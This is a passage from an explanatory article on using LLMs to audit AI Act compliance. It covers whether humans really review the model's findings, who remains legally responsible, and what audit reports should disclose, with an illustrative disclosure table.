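A second survey suggests that firms that require human review often can't prove it took place. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, questioned 134 organisations in June and July 2026. Most expected a person to review AI output before anyone used it. But only 32% monitored or audited how staff used AI tools, and 15% required staff to document AI-assisted work. 11% felt very prepared to answer questions from a regulator, an auditor or a board member about their compliance team's use of AI.

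People also skip approval steps for the AI systems themselves. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) cites a report by the accounting firm EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. A firm under pressure to deploy quickly is unlikely to give its reviewers much time.

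Review time is a simple first test of whether a reviewer checked the findings before signing off. If an LLM auditor reports 32 findings and each takes 20 minutes to check against the file, the reviewer needs almost 11 hours. If the reviewer approved them after half an hour, they didn't check them all. A firm can also add a few false findings to the list and count how many the reviewer removes. It should also add false verdicts of "met" and count how many the reviewer corrects.

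Whether the reviewer sees the model's score before giving their own also matters. The operator of Bhaladhare's audit agent saw the model's scores preselected and changed only two of 90. The model may have been nearly always right, or the operator may have tended to accept the preselected scores. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if the operator had scored a random sample before seeing the model's answers.

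### Who stays responsible

Using a language model doesn't relieve people of legal responsibility. Under Article 47 of the EU AI Act, a provider that draws up the declaration of conformity for its system takes responsibility for the system's compliance, with no exception for providers that relied on an automated review. When a notified body carries out the assessment, Article 33 makes it fully responsible for any tasks it subcontracts. The Act doesn't specifically address assessors' use of language models, but it would be strange if a notified body could pass this responsibility to software when it can't pass it to another company.

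Other kinds of assessment also hold a person or organization responsible for the result. Accreditation bodies hold certifiers of management systems to the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, which makes the certifier responsible for its own decisions. In US financial audits, the audit regulator's standard on supervision makes the partner in charge responsible for the whole engagement. In Australia, Deloitte had to answer for citations that its software had produced, and it gave a partial refund.

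Responsibility also covers the data that the reviewer gives the model. The UK's data regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when they use AI, even when it acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Technical documentation may contain little personal data, but interview transcripts and a hiring tool's logs can contain a lot.

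Ethisphere notes that a compliance team that uses AI to monitor employees or recommend disciplinary action may be the deployer of a high-risk system under the AI Act. The team would then have to provide human oversight, keep records and inform workers. An LLM auditor that only reads technical files would not normally be high-risk, but the same software could be if the team also used it to investigate staff.

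An LLM auditor must account for how the Act divides duties between companies, or it will assign failures to the wrong one. Paul and Nandy explain that a firm building on another company's general-purpose model doesn't normally have to document that model's training data. The model's maker must publish a summary of that data, which the firm can rely on. The firm must document what it controls, such as the data it used to adapt the model and the documents its system searches. A review that marks the firm down for not describing the original training data is wrong, because the Act doesn't normally require the firm to do so.

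### What the report should disclose

Readers can judge a review only if they know how the reviewer carried it out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of six things every AI audit should disclose: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the client selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. For each item, auditors should also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations.

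Published reports fall well short of this. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 in which developers and outside evaluators tested leading AI models. Only seven included any information about the auditors' access and resources. Only three included any about how the auditors were selected, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and these mostly described the contracts of people who took the tests for comparison with the AI. None of the 20 reports specified what change would make its findings out of date.

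The rules don't require much more. Of 21 governance frameworks and company policies, eight called for disclosure about selection, payment and conflicts, and only two about access and resources. The NIST framework covered every item on the list except access and resources. The study scored only whether a report disclosed something, so a report that disclosed having no outside review could still earn full marks.

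These reports concern tests of models, not reviews of documents, but the list adapts easily. An LLM auditor adds several items, because its scores depend on the model, the prompt and the run. A disclosure for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature setting and dates of use |
| Legal text | AI Act, Articles 9 to 15, as amended in July 2026 |
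| Prompts and rubric | Full text attached, unchanged since calibration |
| Runs | Five for each article, all of them reported |
| Spread of scores | Article 14: 2, 2, 3, 2 and 4 |
| Calibration | 60 expert-scored excerpts; model 0.4 points too lenient before correction |
| Evidence seen | 14 documents, two of them partly unreadable; no logs or interviews |
| Human check | One lawyer, nine hours, all findings and a fifth of the "met" verdicts |
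| Conflicts of interest | The provider chose and paid for the auditing tool, which runs on the same vendor's model as the hiring tool |
| Valid until | A change to the hiring tool, its underlying model or the law |

The entry on runs guards against reporting only the best run. The spread shows that the score for Article 14 is less certain than the average of 2.6 alone would suggest. The list of evidence lets readers tell a missing safeguard from a missing document.

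Full disclosure lets a provider tailor its next file to the exact prompt. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details, so an outside assessor could give the full prompt to the regulator and publish only a description. They also acknowledge that small auditors may not have time for thorough reporting, and that readers can't easily verify what a report discloses. If the review is automated and the auditor keeps the files, prompts and raw outputs, someone else can do part of that verification by rerunning the review and checking whether the scores fall within the reported spread.
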